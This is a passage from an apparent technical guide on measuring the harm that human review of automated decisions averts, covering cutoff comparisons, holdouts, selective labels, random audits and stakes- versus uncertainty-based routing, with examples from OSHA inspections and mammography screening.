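If a service escalates every case with an uncertainty score of at least 0.30, software decides a case scoring 0.29 and a person decides one scoring 0.31, though the two are nearly alike. The evaluator fits a curve to the results on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the curves at that point. If decisions are right 71% of the time just below the cutoff and 90% just above it, escalation raises accuracy by about 19 points for cases at the cutoff.

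Comparing cases just above and just below the cutoff works only if nothing else changes abruptly there. Scammers who learned how the score worked might adjust their adverts to stay just below the cutoff, so the adverts on the two sides would no longer be alike. Reviewers might also try harder on escalated cases than on others. Evaluators can't verify the assumption directly, but they can look for signs that it fails, such as a jump in the number of cases at the cutoff or an apparent effect at a fake cutoff where nothing changes.

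In the experiments by Palomba and colleagues, the galaxy data failed both checks. Many photographs had almost the same score, so a small change in score could come with a large change in accuracy. Across the real datasets, most threshold estimates were not significant, partly because few test cases lie close to any one cutoff.

The estimate also applies only to cases near the cutoff. Under the hybrid policy at 50 hours, the cutoff lies within group C, where each review averts 32 units. The average across all 300 reviews is about 75 units, because reviews of D cases avert much more. An evaluator who applied the 32-unit figure to every review would report 9,600 units instead of 22,400. But 32 units for a five-minute review is 384 units an hour, which is exactly the value of the marginal hour. Regression discontinuity is therefore better suited to deciding whether to add reviewers than to measuring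 what the existing ones achieve.

If the cutoff moves as staffing changes, the evaluator can combine results from several cutoffs and, under further assumptions, estimate the effect for the cases between them.

The method can compare harm directly. For example, a payment company could compare fraud losses per transaction on either side of its cutoff without knowing what the software would have decided. The method then also relies less on correct answers, which organisations often have only for the cases they reviewed (the selective labels problem).

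### When the software hides its decisions

An abstaining classifier declines to answer when it is unsure, so the evaluator never sees what it would have said in those cases. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) defines the classifier's counterfactual score as the average score it would have had if it had answered every case. This score matters when people can't always step in. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that hands control to a driver who isn't paying attention.

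If a classifier always abstains on a certain kind of case, an evaluator can't work out its score from its other answers, however many there are, because it could be arbitrarily bad on that kind. Choe and colleagues therefore propose that auditors require vendors to build in a small random chance of answering any case. The evaluator can then predict the score for every case from its characteristics and correct those predictions using the answers the classifier gave, with more weight on the kinds of case it rarely answers. In simulations with 2,000 cases, this method's 95% intervals contained the true difference between two classifiers' scores about 95% of the time and were about half as wide as intervals from weighting alone.

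Palomba and colleagues object that random abstention is impractical and unethical when the alternative is a human expert, because organisations don't choose at random which cases an expert sees. The objection is weaker for an organisation that runs its own software. It can learn what the software would have decided on every case by logging decisions without acting on them, though it may still need randomness to learn what harm those decisions would have done.

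Choe and colleagues also show that the best classifier depends on what the score rewards. In their example, two classifiers are always right on half of the cases. On the other half, A is right 80% of the time and B only 60%, and both abstain on four-fifths of that half. The counterfactual score is higher for A, at 0.90 to 0.80. An older measure, which gives credit for abstaining when the hidden answer is wrong, is higher for B, at 0.72 to 0.66. B abstains on fewer correct answers, but only because it makes more mistakes. Harm averted would be higher for B for the same reason, if reviewers caught the same share of each classifier's errors.

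### Leaving some cases to chance

The most direct way to measure the harm that review averts is a randomised holdout. The organisation randomly selects some of the cases that qualify for review, lets the software's decision stand in those cases, and compares the resulting harm with the harm in the reviewed cases. Because the cases are assigned at random, any systematic difference in harm comes from the review.

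Many organisations already leave qualifying cases unreviewed for lack of time. In the worked example, the stakes policy covers 600 of the 900 cases in group C, and the system can't identify in advance which of the 900 matter most. Choosing the 600 by lottery therefore doesn't increase expected harm, and the other 300 provide a comparison group. Deliberately letting errors stand is still usually unacceptable when they threaten life.

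The holdout estimate is noisy because so few cases contain an error. With 600 reviewed and 300 unreviewed cases, the estimate of harm averted per review would have a 95% margin of error of about 33 units, slightly more than the true value of 32. The organisation would need 16 batches of this size to reduce the margin to about eight units. Logged decisions with second readings would give a margin of about 20 units from the first batch, if the harm figures were right. The two methods complement each other because logging shows precisely which decisions changed, while a holdout tests whether the assumed harm is realistic.

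### A lottery for workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran such a lottery for years, though for inspections rather than automated decisions. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used it to measure how many injuries an inspection averts and to test whether OSHA could have better chosen which workplaces to inspect.

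Without a lottery, it is hard to tell whether inspections reduce injuries. Inspectors go to dangerous workplaces, so inspected sites tend to have more injuries than others even if inspections help. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection can make inspections look more effective than they are, because a site that qualified after one unusually bad year would probably have improved anyway. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that studies with ordinary comparison groups can be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment.

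Each year OSHA made one list of the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates in its survey of hazardous industries, and a second list of about 7,000 with the next highest rates. Each local office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software randomly selected that many workplaces from the office's list. Johnson and colleagues analysed 16,141 entries from the 2001 to 2010 lists, 6,977 of which OSHA had assigned to inspection.

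By the end of the fourth year after listing, inspectors had visited 78% of the assigned workplaces and 28% of the others, some of which had come up in later lotteries. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore understates the effect of an inspection. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that each inspection averted an average of 2.4 serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over five years, a fall of 9%.

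The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports a smaller figure in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. In the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, each inspection averted 0.8 injuries over four years, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). That figure is conservative because it does not adjust for the unassigned workplaces that inspectors visited later. Even so, at the researchers' estimate of about $53,500 in social costs per serious injury, averting 0.8 injuries saves some $43,000, about 12 times the $3,400 an inspection cost OSHA.

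Johnson and colleagues then asked what the same number of inspections could have achieved at other workplaces. They trained one model to predict how many injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many an inspection would avert. According to passages from the paper in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), choosing the workplaces with the most avertable injuries could have averted up to 2.2 times as many injuries as OSHA's actual practice, and choosing those with the most predicted injuries up to 2.1 times as many. A simpler rule, choosing the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years, would have averted 1.9 times as many.

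The first two rules correspond to two ways of ordering a review queue. Ranking by predicted injuries is like ranking by expected harm, while ranking by predicted averted injuries is like ranking by the harm a review would avert, which also depends on the catch rate. Predicting averted injuries gained OSHA little. When Johnson and colleagues checked the rules on the 2007 to 2010 lists alone, predicted injuries did at least as well as predicted averted injuries, within a wide margin of error.

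Predicted injuries are also easier to check. The researchers compared their predictions with later injuries at workplaces that OSHA had not assigned to inspection, and the predictions accounted for about 70% of the variation. They could not check the predicted effect of an inspection on any single workplace, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without one. An organisation that reviews automated decisions has an advantage because it can log what the software would have done in each case.

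Other parts of the study transfer less well. An inspector pushes an employer to change its future conduct rather than correcting a past decision, so the benefit builds up over years and can spread. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* used the same lottery and found that one more inspection lowered the rate of serious injuries at the company's other sites by 2.2% over the next four years. If catching one fraudulent advert similarly deterred the advertiser from placing others, a holdout would understate the benefit of review, because some of the unreviewed adverts would improve too.

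The targeting comparison also held the number of inspections constant, but not the inspectors' hours. OSHA's lists used injury rates, while the alternative rules used numbers of injuries, which tend to be higher at large workplaces. If large workplaces take longer to inspect, the gain per inspector hour would be smaller than the gain per inspection, just as group D's lead over group C shrinks once review time is included.

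## Harm in cases that nobody reviewed

Logged decisions and second readings show what review achieved in the cases that reviewers opened. In the worked example, the cases that nobody opens in 50 hours account for most of the expected harm, 57% even under the hybrid policy. Under the uncertainty policy, reviewers open only cases from group B, so the organisation's records cover only small errors in ambiguous cases. An organisation that added up the harm in those records would conclude that groups C and D cause none, although they account for 56,000 of the 65,600 units of expected harm.

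### The selective labels problem

Evaluators know the right answer only for cases that an earlier decision selected, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for the next hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so its records contain no such outcomes for the people it jailed. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) had the same problem when they compared judges with an algorithm in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, because the judges' past decisions had generated the data. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluation data come from the decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve.

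Automated decisions are easier to evaluate than bail decisions in one respect. Once a judge has jailed a defendant, nobody can find out what that person would have done if released. But a post that no reviewer opened is still in the service's database, and any harm it did has already happened, so the evaluator can open the post later or wait for the harm to become known.

Neither the reviewers nor the software can learn anything about cases that nobody has reviewed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. The county knew whether a child later went into care only if a call worker had referred the call for investigation. They point out that if a model has no true outcomes for some group, it can learn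 nothing about that group without further assumptions, and its predictions for that group are extrapolated from other groups.

They proposed one such assumption, that experts who consistently make the same decision about a kind of case are probably right. In a partly simulated version of the hotline data, a model trained only on investigated calls did poorly on calls that workers confidently screened out, and tests on investigated calls alone didn't reveal the problem. The assumption is plausible for experienced call workers who judge each call separately. It doesn't support an escalation policy that never opens group C, because a fixed rule is consistent whether or not it is right.

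Retraining the software only on reviews of the cases it escalated can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a simple example that can be applied to lending. Every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only the tenth of applicants who have a certain feature. Because all of those accepted repay, each round of retraining gives the feature as much weight as the model allows, although the best weight for the whole population is zero. The training data never include repayments by applicants without the feature, which would correct the error. An escalation model trained only on escalated cases could likewise become increasingly confident about the cases it ignores.

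### What past records can establish

Evaluators can sometimes correct for selection in old records by using inverse-probability weighting, which weights each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of selection. If reviewers happened to open one in two posts with large audiences and one in ten with small audiences, counting each reviewed post in the first group twice and each one in the second group ten times would restore the original mix.

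Reweighting old records gives a correct estimate only under two conditions, which Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) set out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. First, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, selection for review must be unrelated to the right answer for the case. This fails if users report posts because of something the log doesn't record, such as a private joke or a threat that only the victim understands. Second, every kind of case must have had a real chance of selection (overlap). An escalation policy with a fixed threshold breaks this condition because cases below the threshold are never reviewed, and no weighting can make up for their absence.

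Differences in leniency between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the most lenient judges, because they release the most defendants and so reveal the most outcomes. The algorithm being evaluated then picks further defendants to jail from among those released, until it has jailed as many as a stricter judge would. Comparing the outcomes of the remaining defendants and those the stricter judge released shows whether the algorithm or that judge chose better, provided that the lenient and stricter judges faced similar defendants.

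The equivalent in content moderation would be a service that randomly assigns posts to two review sites. Suppose the smaller site opens 20% of its posts and finds errors in 6% of all the posts it receives, while the larger site opens 40% and finds errors in 8%. The larger site's records are enough to test any policy that would have opened only posts that site opened, but not a policy that would have opened others.

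Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out how much such differences reveal about the remaining cases. In this example, the larger site opened an extra 20% of posts and found errors in an extra 2%, so one in ten of the additional reviews found an error. If that rate applied to all posts, the software's overall error rate would be 10%. But Chen and colleagues consider the assumption needed for this step too strong for most purposes. Here it would fail if the posts that only the larger site opened were riskier than the rest. Without the assumption, the records show only that the error rate is between 8% and 68%. It can't be lower than 8%, because the larger site found that many errors, or higher than 68%, because the site confirmed that 32% of the decisions were right.

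Bounds of this kind are always available but often too wide to be useful. Valdrighi and colleagues note that it is valid to assume the probability of a given answer lies between 0 and 1, and that outside knowledge can narrow the range. Under the stakes policy, reviewers leave 9,400 cases unopened. The decisions in those cases could do anywhere from no harm, if all were right, to 790,000 units, if all were wrong. The expected harm is 41,600 units. If the organisation chose the 600 reviewed cases from group C at random, the other 300 should have the same error rate, apart from chance variation. That lowers the upper limit to about 202,000 units, which is still nearly five times the expected harm.

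Wide bounds can still settle some comparisons. Even if every decision in group B were wrong, an hour of review there would avert only 160 units of harm, compared with 384 in group C. An organisation that has reviewed only group C can therefore reject the uncertainty policy without reviewing any cases in B. Liu and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for fairness and accuracy. In some situations, the observed outcomes are enough to show that an existing algorithm is inferior and to construct another that is more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

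The same reasoning can't show whether the stakes policy or the hybrid policy is better. An hour of review averts more harm in group D than in group C if the software is wrong in more than 16% of D cases. Records from group C contain no information about the error rate in group D, so someone has to review some D cases to find out.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the organisation reviews cases drawn by chance with known probabilities, to measure harm rather than to triage. This design meets both conditions for reweighting. Because the organisation sets the probabilities, selection can't depend on anything hidden, and every case can have some chance of being selected. The evaluator weights the harm in each audited case by the inverse of that case's selection probability, then adds up the results to estimate the total.

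Suppose the organisation in the worked example audits 500 of its 10,000 cases, chosen at random, before it escalates any. Each case has a one-in-20 chance of selection, so the evaluator counts each error found 20 times. On average, the sample contains 45 cases from group C and five from group D, and auditors find about one error in each group. Each group C error adds 40,000 units to the estimate, so the result depends heavily on whether the sample includes none, one or two.

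The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is about 42,800 units, or two-thirds of the 65,600 that the audit is meant to measure. Auditors have a 15% chance of finding no error in either C or D. The estimate would then be close to 9,600 units, and the organisation would think its only problem was small errors.

The organisation can make the estimate more precise by auditing high-stakes cases more often. If it draws 500 cases with probability proportional to stakes, the sample will contain about 452 cases from C, 25 from D and 23 from A and B together. Each case in C has about a one-in-two chance of selection, each case in D one in four, and each case in A or B one in 398. After weighting, each error that auditors find adds 3,980 units to the estimate, whichever group it comes from. Auditors find 16 or 17 errors on average, and the standard error falls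 to about 15,900.

Part of this improvement comes from extra time, because cases in C and D take longer to review. The audit by stakes takes about 47 hours, compared with 23 for the uniform audit. In 47 hours, a uniform audit could cover 1,024 cases, with a standard error of 29,900. The audit by stakes is therefore nearly twice as precise in the same time.

| Audit design | Cases | Reviewer hours | Standard error of estimated total |
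|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 500 | 23 | 42,800 |
| Uniform | 1,024 | 47 | 29,900 |
| Half uniform, half by stakes | 672 | 47 | 17,000 |
| By stakes | 500 | 47 | 15,900 |

These figures assume that the draws are independent and that auditors recognise every error. The standard errors are somewhat smaller if no case can be drawn twice. If auditors missed a fifth of errors, as ordinary reviewers do, the estimates would centre on about 52,500 units instead of 65,600, and a larger sample would not correct this. Audited cases therefore need careful second readings, which add to the reviewer hours.

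Sampling by stakes also relies on the organisation's judgement of the stakes. Suppose that six of the 60 errors in group A each did 2,000 units of harm because the system had misjudged the audience. They would add about 12,000 units to the total, but the audit by stakes would have only a 1.5% chance of including any of them. If it did include one, that error alone would add almost 800,000 units to the estimate.

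The half-and-half design in the table gives some protection against such surprises. It draws half of its cases uniformly and half by stakes, so it is 14 times as likely as the pure stakes design to select any given group A case. The chance of including one of the six hidden errors rises to about 19%, while the standard error rises only from 15,900 to 17,000.

### When an audit finds nothing

Errors can exist even when an audit finds none. If the error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* audited cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 300 cases, that chance is 4.9%. An organisation that audits 300 cases and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of audited cases.

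The harm from a 1% error rate depends on the group. In group A, 1% is the true error rate, and it produces only 600 units of harm across 6,000 cases. In group C, the same rate would produce 18,000 units, almost as much as the whole of group D. An organisation that reports a clean audit should therefore also report how much harm remains possible, which is the upper limit on the error rate multiplied by the number of cases and the harm per error.

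The calculation also shows why a single clean audit of the whole workload is weak evidence that harm is low. A uniform sample of 300 includes only about 27 cases from group C. Even if all 27 are correct, the error rate in C could be as high as 10%, which would mean 180,000 units of harm.

### Audit hours and triage hours

Reviewers who spend time on audits have less time for triage. The net effect on harm averted depends on what else they would have done with that time and on whether the organisation acts on the errors they find.

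Suppose an organisation using the hybrid policy moves five of its 50 hours to auditing cases that the policy does not escalate. At the marginal rate of 384 units an hour, it gives up 1,920 units of averted harm. If auditors correct the errors they find, at the usual 80% catch rate, a uniform audit recovers about 390 of those units and an audit by stakes about 1,870. The net loss is therefore roughly 1,530 units for the uniform audit, or 7% of what the policy averts in 50 hours, but only about 50 for the audit by stakes. The audit by stakes loses so little because it mostly selects cases from group C, where reviewers would have spent the five hours anyway.

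Five hours of auditing gives only a rough estimate for a single batch. The audit by stakes would cover about 62 cases, and its estimate of the 40,000 units of harm outside the triage queue would have a standard error of about 32,000. If the workload stayed similar, averaging over ten batches would reduce the standard error to about 10,000. A small permanent audit is therefore more practical than an occasional large one, and it can also detect gradual changes in the software's errors.

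An organisation with a bad policy can learn more from a uniform audit and gives up less by moving reviewer hours to it. Under the uncertainty policy, reviewers avert only 48 units of harm an hour, so moving five hours to the audit would avert more harm even before anyone learned from the results. The audit would have a 37% chance of finding an error in group C or D in the first batch and an 84% chance within four batches. Finding one could lead the organisation to adopt the hybrid policy, which averts 20,000 more units per batch.

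The organisation should record audit hours separately from triage hours. Otherwise a policy with a large audit of unreviewed cases will seem worse at triage than one with no audit.

### An experiment with grant records

Organisations often predict how likely each decision is to be wrong, and they can use these predictions to choose which cases to audit as well as which to escalate. Koomullil (2026) tested this in *Counting Under Disagreement*, using records of 799,675 private grants to American universities, worth $126.4 billion. The aim was to estimate how much of that money was for research. Software had classified all 121,070 distinct short descriptions of the grants' purposes. Misclassifying one description can greatly change the estimate, since the single word "Education" appears on 45,082 records worth $13.9 billion.

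Three people had read 651 of the descriptions independently and then settled their disagreements together. Koomullil hid their answers and revealed each one only when a sampling method selected that description, so different methods could be replayed many times on the same set. The baseline method, the counterpart of auditing by stakes, drew descriptions with probability proportional to their dollar amounts.

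The alternative collected a quarter of its human answers in the same way and used them to train a model that predicted the right label for every text. It then divided its remaining draws between sampling by dollars and sampling by dollars multiplied by the predicted size of the error. Its final estimate started from the model's predictions for all the texts and corrected them with the human answers. With 100 answers in total, its typical error was $1.36 billion, 42% below the baseline's $2.35 billion. With 200 answers, its error was 51% below the baseline's.

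The size of the gain depended on whose labels were treated as correct. When Koomullil used one reader's labels or the majority's instead of the agreed ones, and let the method tune its own model, the reduction at 100 answers was between 9% and 36%. The alternative was better each time, but 42% is near the top of the range.

A version that sampled only by dollars multiplied by predicted error failed when the predictions were uncalibrated. The model in this test gave nearly every text a probability close to 0 or 1, including texts that it had misclassified. The method therefore almost never selected those misclassified texts, and when it did, their very large weights distorted the estimate. With 100 answers, its typical error was $2.39 billion, compared with $1.31 billion for sampling by dollars alone. Going back to an even mix of the two methods reduced the error to $1.41 billion. Koomullil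 recommends calibrating the model first, then keeping part of the budget for draws that could select any text.

In the worked example, the counterpart of those misclassified texts would be a scam advert that the software scored as almost certainly safe. The advert would then have a low chance of both escalation and audit, so the error would probably go unnoticed. An organisation that uses the same score for both purposes needs a minimum audit probability even more than one that uses separate scores.

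Koomullil also tried accepting the software's label wherever it seemed reliable and asking people only about the rest. Under the looser of two standards, the method accepted labels covering 98% of the money, and 2.6% of that money was mislabelled. Because the calculation treated the accepted labels as correct, its supposed 95% confidence intervals contained the true total at most 8% of the time. An organisation makes the same mistake if it audits only the cases that are difficult for its software and assumes the easy ones do no harm.

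The study measures dollars, which are easier to count than harm. It also counts people's answers rather than the time they took, although Koomullil roughly allowed for time by assuming that longer texts take more of it. For the same number of words read, favouring shorter texts cut the error by a further tenth. In the worked example, a similar adjustment, together with exact knowledge of each group's error rate, would lower the standard error of a 47-hour audit from 15,900 to about 14,600. This gain over sampling by stakes is much smaller than the one in the grant study, because the system can't distinguish the safe cases within a group, while the grant model could identify many texts whose label was almost certain.

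Better sampling can't resolve disagreement about the right answer. The estimated total for research varied by $3.93 billion depending on which of the three readers supplied the labels, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval. An organisation whose auditors disagree that much should work on its definitions before it pays for a larger sample.

### Outcomes that surface without review

Some harm comes to light even if no reviewer opens the case. Customers dispute payments, victims of scams ask for refunds, and patients fall ill after a test has cleared them. Learning of these outcomes takes no reviewer time, and they can show how much harm an error did, which a second reading of the case can't.

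As with appeals, however, the share of errors that lead to complaints differs from group to group. Suppose that half of the errors in group C lead to a complaint, but only one in 20 of those in group D. The organisation would receive complaints about nine errors in C and one in D. If it assumed that cases without complaints had no errors, it would estimate the harm at 18,000 units in C, half the true figure, and 1,000 in D, a twentieth of the true figure. It would then probably move reviewers away from D, where an hour of review averts the most harm.

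A random audit can be used to estimate how many errors the complaints miss. Suppose auditors find 20 errors in a random sample, and eight of them had also led to complaints. The complaint rate is then about 40%, so 60 valid complaints would imply about 150 errors. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by checking how many animals in a second catch carry a mark from the first. With only 20 errors, the estimate is rough, and the true complaint rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The evaluator should also do the calculation separately for each group, since an average rate would again hide the errors in D.

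Outcomes can take a long time to surface, so they are better for judging a policy than for running one day to day. They are especially valuable in a trial that randomly assigns cases to two policies. If errors are equally likely to surface under both, the comparison is fair even though some errors never surface.

The largest example is breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Under this system, a radiologist read every mammogram, and a second radiologist also read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total.

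The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. These cancers are found in both groups without anyone rereading the images. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the rate among about 106,000 women was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading.

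The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result met that standard. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to roughly 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, too few for even a trial of this size to distinguish a useful improvement from chance.

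The saving in work was much clearer. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group, a 44% reduction. The trial counted readings, not hours, so the saving in reviewer time may have been different.

These results reflect more than routing. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher, about 30% of the total. Radiologists looked at each of these images first without the marks and then with them. They could see the risk score of every examination and had instructions to call back the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the software was obviously wrong. The marks and scores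 may have raised the catch rate, while the routing reduced the number of readings. Separating these effects would require a third group with the same routing but no marks or visible scores.

The trial also shows why detections are a poor measure of harm averted. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, or more than twice as many per reading. But those 76 additional detections came with only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other cancers might have surfaced at a later screening round, when treatment could have been harder, and some might never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues list such overdiagnosis among the possible side effects they still had to assess. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Lång says that results from the same women's future screening rounds will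 help establish the long-term benefits and risks.

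## How stakes-based, uncertainty-based and hybrid routing compare on labelled data

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by testing escalation policies on fully labelled datasets. Each policy picks cases to escalate, the researchers look up or simulate the reviewer's decisions, and they add up the harm from the errors that remain. Stakes-based, uncertainty-based and hybrid routing each do best under some conditions, which is largely why the best policy differs from one dataset to the next.

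### When each kind of routing is best

For a fixed number of reviewer hours, the best policy ranks cases by the chance of error times the harm per error times the catch rate, divided by review time. If harm, catch rate and review time are the same for every case, only the chance of error affects the order, so uncertainty-based routing is best. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) relies on this result. When every error has the same loss and every review has the same penalty, the best rule escalates any case whose chance of error is above a fixed threshold.

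If every case instead has the same chance of error, only harm affects the order, so stakes-based routing is best. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a rule that covers both situations, in which software declines to decide when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from declining.

Neither condition has to hold exactly. Because the score is a product, the factor that varies most usually has the most influence on the ranking. In the worked example, harm per error varies by a factor of 200 and the chance of error by a factor of 30. The stakes policy averts 86% as much harm as the hybrid policy, and the uncertainty policy averts 11% as much. The three policies would agree if the most uncertain cases were also the most harmful. They differ most when the software assigns high confidence to its most harmful errors, as in group C.

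Fraud research considered stakes early, probably because a transaction's value is an easy way to measure them. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) points out that a $50 investigation of a $5 transaction makes no sense, however uncertain the software is. In *A new perspective on classification*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) trained a model to rank tasks by expected profit when investigators have limited time. Across a range of applications, this approach earned more than ranking tasks by a classifier's predictions.

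*FraudFox* (2026) derives a curve, based on price and the probability of fraud, that separates orders to pass from orders to investigate. Suppose an investigation costs $5, and investigating an honest customer costs a further $10 in goodwill plus the seller's 10% margin on the sale. A $1,000 order is worth investigating if the probability of fraud is above about 11%. The threshold is 57% for a $20 order, and a $5 order is never worth investigating.

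A hybrid policy needs good estimates of both factors, and a bad estimate of one can make it worse than a policy that ignores that factor. Suppose the software in the worked example wrongly estimates group C's chance of error at 0.1% instead of 2%. The estimated harm of leaving a C case alone falls from 40 units to 2, below the 3 units for a B case. Reviewers would then move from group D to group B and avert 16,800 units in 50 hours. The stakes policy, which doesn't use the chance of error, would still avert 19,200.

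*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which of a language model's answers to financial questions people should check. When people could check 20% of the answers, policies based on the model's output caught between 7% and 25% of its confident errors, while checking at random would catch about 20%. Small classifiers that read the model's internal activations caught 26% to 40%.

### When one kind of error costs more than the other

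*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) changed the stakes while keeping the software, cases and reviewers the same. The study used 500 chest X-rays, software that estimated the chance of five conditions, and the recorded answers of five radiologists. For each radiologist, the right answer was the majority view of the other four. Each policy chose a share of the images for review, and a statistical model then combined the radiologist's answer with the software's estimate to reach a decision.

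The table shows the average gain per image, compared with no review, when a fifth of the images went to a radiologist. A correct decision earned 1 point, or 5 when it avoided the more serious kind of error.

| Relative costs | Uncertainty only | Uncertainty and costs | Uncertainty, costs and a model of the reader | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.164 | 0.076 |
| Misses cost five times as much | 0.149 | 0.189 | 0.191 | 0.109 |
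| False alarms cost five times as much | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

When misses and false alarms were equally harmful, the first two policies chose the same images, as expected under the equal-stakes condition. Both prioritised images that the software scored close to 50%. When a miss was five times as harmful as a false alarm, it became worth treating a condition as present at any probability above one in six (about 17%). The images most worth reviewing were then those scored near that threshold, and the policy that accounted for this difference in harm gained 27% more than the one that didn't.

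When false alarms were the worse error, review had almost no benefit under any policy. Treating a condition as present was worthwhile only if the software put its probability above 83%, and few images came close to that. A radiologist's answer could therefore change the estimate a lot without changing the decision. Shah and colleagues prove that the expected value of a review equals the expected gain from the decisions it changes, so an uncertain case is not worth reviewing if no possible answer would change the decision.

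Predicting how the radiologist would respond added 14% to the gain when errors were weighted equally, but only about 1% when misses were weighted more heavily. That prediction plays a similar role to the catch rate in the harm formula. The near-zero gains in the last row are partly due to the study design, which allowed the statistical model's output to override the radiologist's decision, whereas in most moderation queues the reviewer's decision is final.

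### A better error ranking that led to higher costs

The river-temperature study by Yu and colleagues shows how a policy can rank errors well and still incur too high a total penalty from errors and reviews. The software used weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles would exceed 18°C, above which water can harm salmon, on each day from August to November. The researchers trained it on data from before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, and it was right on 92.7% of those days. They set the penalty at 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review.

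One policy, known as Chow's rule, took the risk of error directly from the software's stated confidence. Another used a second model that estimated the risk from six groups of signals, including confidence, disagreement between models and how unusual the day's conditions were. The second model was slightly better at ranking errors, placing a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct decision 88.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for confidence alone. But the confidence rule had the lower daily loss, at 0.416 compared with 0.567 for the learned model.

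In the table, the remaining harm is the total cost minus the cost of reviews. The last two columns show the harm averted per review, relative first to the software alone and then to a cost-sensitive version that predicted a warm day even when the probability was low. Reviewers in this comparison never made mistakes.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day | Remaining harm per day | Harm averted per review (vs software alone) | Harm averted per review (vs cost-sensitive software) |
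|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rule | 31.0% | 0.416 | 0.106 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Learned risk model | 44.0% | 0.567 | 0.127 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Cost-sensitive software, no review | 0% | 0.596 | 0.596 | | |
| Second heuristic | 55.1% | 0.814 | 0.263 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| First heuristic | 74.8% | 1.244 | 0.496 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Software alone | 0% | 2.63 | 2.63 | | |

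Extra reviews account for most of the gap between the top two policies. The learned model sent 13 percentage points more of the days to review, which added 0.130 of the 0.151 difference in cost. Because a miss cost 100 times as much as a review, any day that the software called safe was worth reviewing if the chance of error was above 1%. Deciding where to stop reviewing therefore requires telling a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, a precision that isn't needed to rank errors well. The learned model had only 1,195 days to learn from, about 8% of them errors, which is too few to make that distinction.

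A purely stakes-based policy would have matched the learned model's cost of 0.567 a day. The stakes here depend only on the software's answer, since a wrong "safe" costs 100 and a wrong "too warm" costs 3, so the policy would review every day the software called safe and no others. The published figures imply that there were 511 such days, or 42.3% of the total. The learned model probably chose nearly the same days, because its review rate levelled off at 44.0% as the researchers raised the cost of a miss.

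The first heuristic, a hand-built formula, escalated 93.2% of the software's errors but cost more than reviewing every day. The study's cost figures imply that the software's 88 errors were 30 misses and 58 false alarms, and that the six errors the heuristic failed to escalate were all misses. It therefore caught every false alarm but only 80% of the misses, which cost more per error, and it used reviews on three-quarters of the days.

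The table's last column shows how much the comparison depends on what the organisation would do without reviewers. Compared with the software alone, every policy averts much more harm than its reviews cost. But an organisation can make its software more cautious without using reviewer time. Compared with that more cautious software, only the confidence rule and the learned model avert more than the 1 unit that a review costs, the learned model only just. An organisation should set its software's threshold sensibly before it credits reviewers with the improvement.

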